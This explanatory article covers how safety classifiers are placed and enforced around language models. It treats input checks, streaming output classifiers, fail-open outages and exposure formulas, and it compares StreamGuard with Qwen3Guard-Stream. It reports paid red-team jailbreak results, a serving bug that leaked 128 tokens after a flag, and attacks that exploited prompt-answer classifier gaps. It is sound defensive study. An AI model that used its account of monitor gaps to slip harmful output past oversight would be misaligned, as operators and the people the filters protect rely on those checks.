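# Where safety classifiers can be enforced: the serving process and the weights of open models

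## What runs when a language model answers, and who runs it

A safety classifier is a program that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run classifiers alongside the language model, the system that writes the answers, and use the scores to stop answers that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The classifier and the language model are separate pieces of software. The serving process connects them. It is the program that loads the model, generates text with it and passes text between the model and the user. A classifier can check a conversation only if the serving process sends it the conversation.

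### From prompt to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A language model does arithmetic, so the serving process first has to turn this question, called the prompt, into numbers. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up each token's number in a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

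The serving process usually adds text to what the user writes. gpt-oss-120b's chat format uses special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends and to label its author. OpenAI trained the model to prioritize system instructions over the application developer's, and the developer's over the user's. Whoever runs the model can therefore put standing instructions ahead of the question about cleaning products, and the person asking may never see them.

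The model consists of a description of a network, which is a fixed sequence of calculations arranged in layers, and the weights (or parameters), which are the numbers that training produced and that those calculations use. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights. Each token enters the first layer as a list of 2,880 numbers, and every layer revises that list using its own weights and what it has computed for earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations differ for every text and exist only on the machines doing the calculation.

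gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, because each layer contains 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses four of them at a time.

After the last layer, the model outputs the probability that each entry in the token list comes next. Jay Mody's tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* shows this step with a list of seven tokens. The words "not all heroes wear" go in as the numbers 1, 0, 2 and 4, and the model gives the highest probability to number 6, which is "capes".

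The model only produces probabilities for the next token. Ordinary code outside the model then picks a token from them. Mody's code always picks the most likely one, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out is rare today in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. Common alternatives pick at random, favouring more likely tokens. The choice of method changes the resulting text substantially, so the wording of an answer depends partly on software outside the model.

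Once the code has picked a token, it appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repetition is called the decoding loop. *Text generation*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the well-known downloadable models, says that the model predicts from the prompt together with its own earlier output. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the rounds must run in order because each token depends on the one before it. Software can store some of the activations for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, which reduces the computation in each round.

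Raschka lists three conditions that end the loop: the model produces a special end-of-text token, the answer reaches a maximum length, or the application applies its own stopping rule. The application's rule is the one that matters for safety classifiers, because the surrounding program can stop the answer after any round, and an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds.

Finally, the serving process turns the token numbers back into text and displays it. gpt-oss-120b labels its output by channel, with "analysis" for its reasoning, "commentary" for calls to outside tools and "final" for the answer meant for the user. These labels indicate who should see each part, but the serving process controls what users see and could show them everything.

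### A weights file is data

The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, about the size of a dozen films. OpenAI got them that small by storing most of them at 4.25 bits each. Developers commonly publish weights in a format called Safetensors, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a short header followed by raw numbers, with no executable content. Hugging Face designed it to replace pickle, an older format whose files could carry code that ran as soon as somebody opened them. To run a model stored in Safetensors, a separate program has to read the numbers into memory and do the calculations.

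The program that runs a language model can be short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small one in 200 lines of Python, including the tokenizer and decoding loop. Karpathy describes everything that larger systems add as "just efficiency." Running a model with a trillion weights efficiently is a serious engineering problem, and most people leave it to existing serving software. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular tools for running downloaded models.

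### Operators, closed weights and open weights

The operator is whoever controls the serving process. It may be the company that trained the model, a hosting company, or the person asking the questions. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes running a model on one's own hardware, running it on rented cloud machines, and leaving the infrastructure to another organisation. Someone who rents bare machines and installs the serving software is still the operator, because that person decides what the software does, while someone who sends prompts to a managed service is only a user.

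A single model can have several operators at once. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, is an example. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can use it through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Amazon is the operator on Bedrock, and customers who download the same weights are the operators of their own copies.

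Cost limits who can be an operator in practice. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $200,000 or more upfront, not counting servers. The largest models of late 2026 are several times bigger. Few people will run one at home, but a company or a well-funded group could, and renting hardware reduces the upfront cost.

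The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets programs send prompts directly). Michaelov and colleagues describe what these users reach as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Besides one or more language models, the procedure may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components. Outsiders can't reliably tell which component is responsible for what. If the chatbot declines to discuss cleaning products, for example, the user doesn't know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

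An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Michaelov and colleagues set a slightly stricter standard that also requires the tokenizer, a full account of the network, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. An open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that most open-weight releases withhold the training data and the training code. Without these, a recipient could not rebuild the model from scratch.

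The gpt-oss release is fairly typical of open-model downloads, though it includes more than some. OpenAI supplied the weights, a description of the network, the tokenizer, a guide to the chat format with working code, and basic versions of the programs that let the model browse the web or run Python. The download does not include OpenAI's servers, its logs of past conversations, its customer accounts or the classifiers that run beside its own products. OpenAI warns in the model card that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its API. It also explains that it called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems.

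### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard, in this setting, is anything meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. Sorted by when it acts on a request, it can sit in four places:

- Before generation. An input classifier scores the prompt, and if the score is too high the serving process never starts the decoding loop.
- During generation. A streaming classifier scores the unfinished answer every so many tokens, and the serving process breaks off the loop when the text turns dangerous.
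- After generation. The operator reviews stored conversations and closes the account of a customer who keeps asking for help with malware. Anthropic, which makes Claude, can shut down accounts as well as screen prompts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.
- In the weights. The developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, or keeps dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI took the data route with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material on cyberattacks before it released the model.

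Moonshot's case gives some idea of how much a safeguard in the weights can change a model's abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version Moonshot trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. This is a modest reduction, and the released model is still far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

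Developers of closed models often use all four places together. A user can get much the same short apology from any of them, but the safeguards depend on different things. An input classifier needs a serving process that calls it and waits for the score. A streaming classifier needs a decoding loop that pauses for it or at least acts on its result. Closing an account works only on a service that has accounts. The effects of training are stored in the weights file and go wherever it goes, though anyone who receives the file can edit it. Assessing a safeguard therefore requires knowing who can switch it off: the user, the operator, the developer, or nobody.

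The answer matters more in late 2026 than it used to, because models close to the strongest available are now open to download. One is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that it had scored 55 on the independent tester Artificial Analysis's scale, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Its weights were on Hugging Face by November 5, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026). The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon (2026) followed with Ergo. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on one public coding benchmark (74.2% against 71.3%) and much lower on a private one (65.4% against 85.3%).

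## How the serving process checks prompts and unfinished answers

The code that calls the classifiers and acts on their scores is short. In the simplified version below, `score` calls the classifier, and STOP and DOUBT are thresholds set by the operator.

```
1   if score(prompt) >= STOP: log it, refuse, end
2   answer = ""; held = ""
3   repeat until the model finishes:
4       batch  = generate the next k tokens
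5       answer = answer + batch
6       held   = held + batch
7       s = score(prompt, answer)
8       if s >= STOP: log it, delete held, end
9       if s < DOUBT: send held to the user; held = ""
10  if held is not empty: run a second check, then send or delete it
```

Line 1 is the input check. If the prompt's score reaches STOP, the serving process refuses and the language model never runs. Otherwise the decoding loop starts and pauses after every k tokens, where k is the polling interval. Line 7 scores the prompt together with the whole answer so far, because a few tokens alone rarely mean much.

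A score of STOP or more ends the answer, and the user never sees the newest batch. A score below DOUBT releases the batch. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the batch waits on the server while the model writes another k tokens, which may make clear whether to release the batch or end the answer. Line 10 handles an answer that finishes while part of it is still waiting. A service with a single threshold doesn't need DOUBT or line 10.

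Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used two separate programs, one that read only the prompt and one that read only the answer. Anthropic replaced them with a single exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Like the listing, it first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches together with the prompt.

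Without the lines that call `score` and act on the result, the listing is an ordinary decoding loop, and the model writes the same text.

### What a check on the prompt can establish

Services differ in what they pass to the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues built one from a fine-tuned language model, and it read the entire input, which can be long. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and answers averaged 607. Earlier turns and pasted documents presumably account for most of the difference.

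The filter on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, checks a narrower range of text. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, it checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates each as safe, low, medium or high. Customers can also have it scan documents for hidden instructions aimed at the model, but only if they mark where each document begins and ends.

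An input classifier has to produce its score before any answer exists, however much text it reads. For example, a parent clearing out a cupboard and someone planning a poisoning could use exactly the same words to ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One model might reply with a list of bottles to keep apart, while another might give far more detail than a parent needs. The score would be the same in both cases because the prompt is the same.

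Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how well a prompt's label predicts whether a model's answer will comply with a malicious intent. They gave 6,000 prompts from four public datasets to each of seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each answer complied. Dropping 56 unclear cases left 41,944 pairs of prompt and answer. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. Gemini agreed with one of them on 95% and with the other on 93%, about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

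The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, yet only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. The prompt's label matched the harmfulness of the answer in 50.46% of prompt-answer pairs. Whether a prompt drew a harmful answer also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven.

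Because 53% of prompts were labelled malicious and under 4% of answers were harmful, agreement could not have exceeded about 51%, however good the labels were. The measured agreement of 50.46% is therefore not evidence that the prompt labels were random. The published rates imply that roughly 97% of the harmful answers followed prompts labelled malicious. Blocking every such prompt would have stopped nearly all of the harm, but the false alarms would have blocked more than 20,000 exchanges that ended harmlessly.

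The false alarms need careful interpretation. In one of the four datasets, "malicious" means a request for something harmful, but in two others it means a prompt injection, an attempt to override the model's instructions that may not involve anything dangerous. By the study's counts, injections make up about 84% of the malicious prompts, so the result is weaker evidence about filters for weapons or malware requests than the headline figure suggests. The study also counts a refusal as a safe answer. When a filter blocks a prompt that the model would have declined anyway, the user loses little, perhaps only the offer of a harmless alternative.

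In a more direct comparison from the same study, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on their data and tested them with and without the answer. When four of them saw only the prompt, 46% to 49% of the exchanges they flagged were harmful. When they also saw the answer, the share rose to between 58% and 64%. For the fifth, Meta's Llama Guard, the share rose from 7% to 75%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to input checks because all five had trained on prompts together with answers. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better.

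An input check can still block most of the attacks that get past refusal training. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to get past the safeguards on a Claude model. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the attempts succeeded. An input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. But that prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is much too strict for ordinary use. An input classifier with a tolerable rate of false alarms has to let more attacks through to the later check.

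Cunningham and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks that got past an input classifier were often detectable once the model had begun to answer. An operator can balance prompt and answer checks differently for each kind of harm. Mishra and colleagues suggest blocking at the prompt for the most severe categories and monitoring the answer for everything else.

### Holding text back or sending it at once

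Chat services usually stream an answer, showing it while the model is still generating it. At 80 tokens a second, a 607-token answer takes more than seven seconds, and few people want to wait that long to see any text. But during streaming, the service has text that no classifier has scored yet. It can hold each batch until the check passes, as the listing does, or send every token immediately and cut the answer off later if a check fails. The second option would mean moving the "send" instruction in the listing from line 9 up to line 4.

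Amazon's hosting service Bedrock offers two modes for scanning answers as they are generated. In synchronous mode, which is the default according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock's filters, called guardrails, collect one or more chunks of the answer and scan them before passing them on. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends chunks as soon as they are ready and scans them in the background. If the scan finds disallowed content, Bedrock blocks later chunks, but the user keeps what has already arrived. Bedrock can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers in this mode, which makes sense because masking has to happen before the text is sent.

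Bedrock also runs agents, which are models that carry out tasks with outside tools. Customers can set the polling interval for agents. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* page gives the default as 50 characters, or about 12 tokens of English at roughly four characters per token. In the page's example, the greeting "Hello, I am an Agent" arrives in six pieces at an interval of 3 characters and whole at 20 or more. A longer interval means fewer calls to the filter and choppier text.

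Azure also holds text back by default. The alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token without waiting for filtering. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees a filtering signal within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is about 250 tokens, or a long paragraph. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter for internal development tools and creative-writing assistants.

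A sample exchange in Microsoft's documentation shows what the delay can look like. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", which Azure's filter for copyrighted text should stop. The service starts sending the answer one token at a time, then ends the stream with a message that contains no text and reports a violation. The report covers characters 65 to 1,056 of the conversation, so the user had already received about 990 characters when the filter acted.

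Microsoft advises customers who choose this mode to build redaction into their applications, so that flagged text is removed from the screen. This can keep an ordinary user from reading the text, but it does much less against someone who wants it, because the text has already reached a device or program outside Microsoft's control and that person may have saved it.

### How much text gets out

Four quantities determine how much harmful text a user can receive before an answer stops:

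- k, the polling interval in tokens
- r, the speed of generation in tokens per second
- L, the time one check takes in seconds
- d, the number of harmful tokens the model writes before the classifier can recognise the answer as harmful

Suppose the service releases text immediately. The model writes d harmful tokens before the answer becomes recognisable. In the worst case this happens just after a check, on the first token of a new batch, so the model writes another k − 1 tokens before the next check starts. That check takes L seconds, during which the model writes and sends rL more tokens. The user therefore receives up to about

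d + (k − 1) + rL

harmful tokens. If the loop pauses for each check, the last term disappears.

If the service holds each batch back until it has been checked, the first token in the batch waits longest, about (k − 1)/r seconds for the batch to fill plus L seconds for the check. The classifier can't withdraw a batch that has already passed. If an answer becomes recognisable as harmful only at its fortieth harmful token, some or all of the first 39 may already be on the user's screen.

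The table works this through as an illustration, with a model that writes 80 tokens a second and a check that takes 0.1 seconds.

| Polling interval | Immediate release, d = 0: most harmful text shown | Holding back: longest delay | Immediate release, d = 40: most harmful text shown | Holding back, d = 40: most harmful text shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 23 tokens (0.29 s) | 0.29 s | 63 tokens | 39 tokens |
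| 200 tokens | 207 tokens (2.6 s) | 2.6 s | 247 tokens | 39 tokens |

When d = 0, the classifier can recognise the answer from its lead-in, before the first harmful token, and the exposure in seconds equals the delay from holding back. An operator who switches from one mode to the other trades seconds of possible harm in rare answers for the same number of seconds of waiting in every answer.

When d is larger, a longer polling interval increases exposure under immediate release but can reduce it under holding back, because the classifier reads more text before any of it is sent. With 16-token batches and d = 40, at least 24 harmful tokens always reach the user, because the passage is longer than a batch. With 200-token batches, the user sees none of the 40 tokens if they all fall inside one batch, which happens about four times in five if the passage is equally likely to start anywhere in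 a batch. The drawback is that the answer arrives in bursts of up to 200 tokens, two and a half seconds apart.

A check time of 0.1 seconds is at the upper end of the range Microsoft gives its customers, which is about 50 to 100 milliseconds of added delay at each point where a filter runs. This is general guidance from a vendor, and checks could well take longer on a long text or a busy server. At 80 tokens a second, the model generates 4 to 8 tokens during that delay. That is a sizeable part of the 23-token exposure at k = 16 but hardly matters at k = 200, where nearly all of the exposure comes from the polling interval. An operator with long intervals therefore reduces exposure more by checking more often than by using a faster classifier.

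Checking more often slows the answer down if the loop pauses for each check. The average Claude.ai answer is 607 tokens long and needs 38 checks at k = 16. At 0.1 seconds each, they would add 3.8 seconds to an answer that takes 7.6 seconds to write. At k = 200 there are four checks, which add 0.4 seconds. Letting the model write the next batch while the classifier scores the last one avoids most of this delay, but wastes some computation whenever the answer has to stop.

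The smallest interval is one token. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier produces a score at every token, and a probe, which reads the model's activations as the model writes, can do the same with almost no extra computation. With k = 1 and a negligible check time, only d remains. The next section explains how the classifier and the probe work.

Sharma and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of d alone. They took 10,000 answers that a Claude model had given to jailbreak attempts, and their classifiers blocked 96.7% of these attempts. For each answer that the output classifier blocked, they kept only the text up to the first token whose score crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge whether this fragment was already harmful. The fragment was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts. The simulation assumes that the text stops at exactly that token, so a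 service that polls every 200 tokens and releases text immediately would leak more.

### What happens after a flag

When the serving process blocks a prompt or stops an answer, it also has to notify the user or the user's program. On Azure, a flagged prompt returns an error instead of an answer. The error lists each category with its severity and includes a message asking the customer to change the prompt and try again. These details help a developer whose harmless question was flagged by mistake, but they also help someone testing where the limits are. When the filter stops a streamed answer partway, the last chunk gives "content_filter" as the reason the answer ended. The customer still pays for the tokens the model wrote before that point.

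When a streaming classifier intervenes in Claude's API, the calling program receives the text generated up to that point and a stop reason of "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that the service adds no explanatory message, so the developer has to write one. The developer also has to remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, presumably because the next prompt includes the old text and the classifier scores it again. Anthropic supplies a test phrase that always triggers a refusal, so developers can check how their application handles one before a real user encounters it.

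These codes also help identify which component refused, something people using a chatbot usually can't tell. On Claude's API, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, a streaming classifier's intervention has its own stop reason, and a failed input check returns an error code. A newer edition of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also describes a category and an explanation included with the stop reason, and covers retrying the request on a different model. The application's developer decides whether users see any of this information.

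Many flags should not end the answer. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a first check that uses little compute runs on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system ran through December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live traffic without controlling it. The first check escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. A service that refused every exchange the first check escalated would therefore have refused roughly a hundred times as many.

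When an exchange is escalated, the serving process must either hold back the text or send it while the second classifier runs. Holding it back makes about one exchange in eighteen pause for longer than usual, nearly always unnecessarily. If the process sends the text instead, users are exposed for longest to the exchanges most likely to be harmful. Since so few exchanges are affected, holding the text back seems better when the potential harm is serious.

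The mildest response is to record the flag and let the answer continue. In Azure's "annotate only" mode, which Microsoft allows only for approved customers, the filter reports what it found but blocks nothing. Microsoft separately monitors use of the service for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking its terms. A record of flags helps with this even when each answer seemed harmless, because forty flags from one person in a day suggest misuse more strongly than one does. However, the user already has the answer by the time anyone reads the record.

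### When the classifier is down

The listing at the start of this section works only if `score` always returns a number, but real classifiers run on servers that crash, lose their network connection or get more requests than they can handle. The operator has to decide in advance what the loop does when it doesn't get a score.

When a check stops working, a system that fails open carries on without it, while one that fails closed refuses to answer, or makes the user wait, until the check works again. The terms come from engineering, where, for example, the lock on a fire exit should open in a power cut and the lock on a bank vault should stay shut.

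Azure's filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes and the customer receives the model's unfiltered answer. The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error object inside it with the message "The contents are not filtered". *Content filtering* advises customers to check for this object, so noticing the failure depends on code each customer has to write. A later edition of Microsoft's documentation keeps the same rule.

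If a service fails open, text can pass unchecked when the classifier is too slow, even if it isn't broken. The share of harmful text that the classifier catches when it runs therefore overstates the protection such a service provides, especially if the classifier often doesn't run.

But a fail-closed rule turns every classifier outage into an outage of the service, even though most requests are harmless. A hospital or bank that has built a product on a hosted model doesn't want it to stop because a hate speech filter is overloaded. Failing open is probably the right choice for content such as swearing or mild violence, where a few unfiltered minutes do little damage.

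Blocking requests when a classifier fails is easier to justify for the harms that Anthropic built its classifiers to stop, such as help with biological weapons, where a single complete answer could matter and an hour of downtime is only an inconvenience. The serving process could block requests when a weapons classifier fails but allow them when a profanity filter fails. It could also send requests to a less capable model until the classifier recovers.

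### The error that let 128 tokens through

The serving process can also briefly fail to act on a classifier's output even when the classifier works perfectly. Sharma and colleagues describe a test of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers in which this happened. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that 183 of them took an active part and that the combined effort exceeded 3,000 hours.

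One report at first seemed to have succeeded. Anthropic then found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a mistake in the code around the classifier let the serving process keep sending text. Participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, or roughly 95 English words.

The bug adds 128 tokens to the exposure given by the formula above. A service with a 16-token interval and the speeds in the table would show up to 151 harmful tokens instead of 23. A better classifier would not have helped much, because users would still see 128 more tokens after an earlier flag.

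Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed the mistake, because its scores were correct. People found it by attacking the complete service, and Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the serving infrastructure along with the classifiers. After they excluded the faulty case, none of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

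## How a classifier judges an unfinished answer, and what it costs

A streaming classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels usually apply to finished answers. Suppose an answer begins "Bleach is a common disinfectant, and when it comes into contact with". It could continue with a safety warning or with instructions for making a toxic gas. If the training set contains one answer of each kind, the same opening is labeled "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other.

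Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy (BCE). If p is the classifier's probability that the answer is harmful, the loss is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. For the opening about bleach, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a core problem of streaming classification, because the text so far is harmless and should get a low score.

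The value 0.5 makes sense as a forecast within that training set, because BCE pushes p towards the share of answers with a given opening that turn out harmful. In real traffic that share is tiny for most openings, so a classifier trained on a set full of weapons instructions may give ordinary openings too high a p.

### Three ways to learn from prefixes

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict the final label from every prefix. The classifier is a language model with an extra output layer that gives a raw score z at each token, and the function σ turns a raw score into a probability. For an answer of T tokens, with y = 1 if the whole answer is harmful and y = 0 if not, the loss is

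loss = λ · N + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

N is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from a language model, and λ sets how much it counts. The probability at token t is a mixture:

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t))

The number ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The maximum matches how a service uses the scores, because a single high score anywhere stops the answer and the service can't undo the stop. Training on the maximum from the start was unstable because it corrects only the highest token score.

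The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba looked instead for the token at which an answer becomes unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the team labelled training data for its open-weight classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models write k continuations, and a classifier that reads full texts rates every completed answer. A much larger model then judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The boundary is

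b = the first token i where at least 85% of the k completed answers are flagged, and the judge rates prefix i unsafe

Tokens before b get the label "safe", while b and everything after it get the label of the whole answer. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all T tokens. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotators in a pilot. The judge is there because language models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless openings. In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after two unsafe tokens in a row.

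Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, dropped the boundary and made the forecast explicit. Their classifier, StreamGuard, estimates

V(x, prefix) = E[ O(x, prefix + continuation) ]

where x is the prompt, O is a judge's harm score between 0 and 1 for the completed answer, and E is the average over continuations that language models would plausibly write. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the training target is the mean score of M sampled continuations:

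v = (O₁ + O₂ + … + O_M) / M

The main version uses 16 continuations (M = 16), four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between StreamGuard's score and v at every token except the last, where the label of the actual answer replaces v as the target.

Suppose a prefix contains nothing harmful yet, but 90% of its continuations are harmful. The Qwen team's method labels the prefix safe because the judge finds nothing wrong with it. StreamGuard's target for the same prefix is about 0.9, so a service could stop the answer before the harmful part.

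StreamGuard's training target is fairly close to that of Sharma and colleagues, since both methods push the score towards the expected harmfulness of the finished answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate this from the one ending that each unfinished answer has in the training set, whereas StreamGuard averages over 16 endings, which makes the target less noisy but takes far more computation to prepare.

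Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe answers from the Qwen team's own test set. Human annotators had marked the sentence where each answer first turned unsafe. A stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The last column uses a separate set of harmless answers that share many words with dangerous ones.

| Classifier | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
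|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion weights | 95.0 | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion | 97.2 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 96.8 | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 3 billion | 97.6 | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 95.9 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 97.5 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

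At the largest size, StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 unsafe answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. The F1 column adds little. F1 combines recall (the share of unsafe answers that the classifier flags) with precision (the share of flags that are correct), but precision is always 100% in this test because every answer is unsafe. A program that flagged everything would score a perfect F1, so the false-alarm column is essential. StreamGuard does better on false alarms at two sizes and worse at the middle one.

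"On time" is also a lenient standard, since a user could read most of a harmful sentence before an on-time stop. StreamGuard's training also relied partly on its rival, since a Qwen3Guard model scored the continuations used in it. Still, the gain in recall appears at all three sizes, and forecasting looks like a modest improvement.

The method of combining the 16 scores affects the balance between on-time stops and false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst continuation's score instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%.

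Kavumba and colleagues timed streaming classifiers at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A model writing 80 tokens a second takes 12.5 milliseconds per token, so a classifier can finish its check before the next token is ready.

In the Qwen team's accuracy tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete answers. It had more trouble with the rambling reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 569 such examples, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens only about two thirds of the time.

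### Training data from written rules

A classifier that detects text about chemical weapons needs many examples of such text, which few people would want to collect by hand. Sharma and colleagues generated their examples from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that define which topics are harmful and which are harmless. The harmful topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include high-school chemistry and the composition of common cleaning products.

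A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse wrote prompts on each topic and answered them. Another model removed any refusals. Software then created more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate a new set of examples.

Including the harmless rules raised the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry gives it high scores. The operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking chemistry students' harmless questions, which lets more attacks through.

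Sharma and colleagues published results for two systems that are easily confused. The prototype held up well against paid attackers, none of whose reports contained fully detailed answers to more than five of the ten questions, but it refused far too many ordinary requests. The better-known efficiency figures come from a later system focused on chemical weapons, which was tested against automated attacks instead of paid attackers.

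This later system used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They increased computation by 23.7%.

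Most of that compute went to prompts, which are so much longer than answers on Claude.ai that they made up 97% of what the two classifiers processed.

Refusal rates differ widely between users, which an average doesn't show. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for experts. When Sharma and colleagues applied the newer method to the prototype's rules, which cover more than chemistry, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

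The prototype had a clean record, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a domain.

### Reading the prompt and answer together

The 2025 output classifier did not receive the prompt, and some answers are harmful only when read with the prompt. "Combine the first with the third and keep the lid on" could come from a recipe, but it could be dangerous instructions if the prompt listed chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks on the older system that exploited this gap.

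The attacks also had a drawback for the attacker, because they made the model less capable while it answered. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% in one example and 32% in another. The drop varied enough that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find techniques that reduce the model's capability less.

An exchange classifier closes the gap by reading the prompt and the partial answer as one text. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier on the growing exchange, with no special training. This used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, now read the answers.

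To compare the systems, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, with rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

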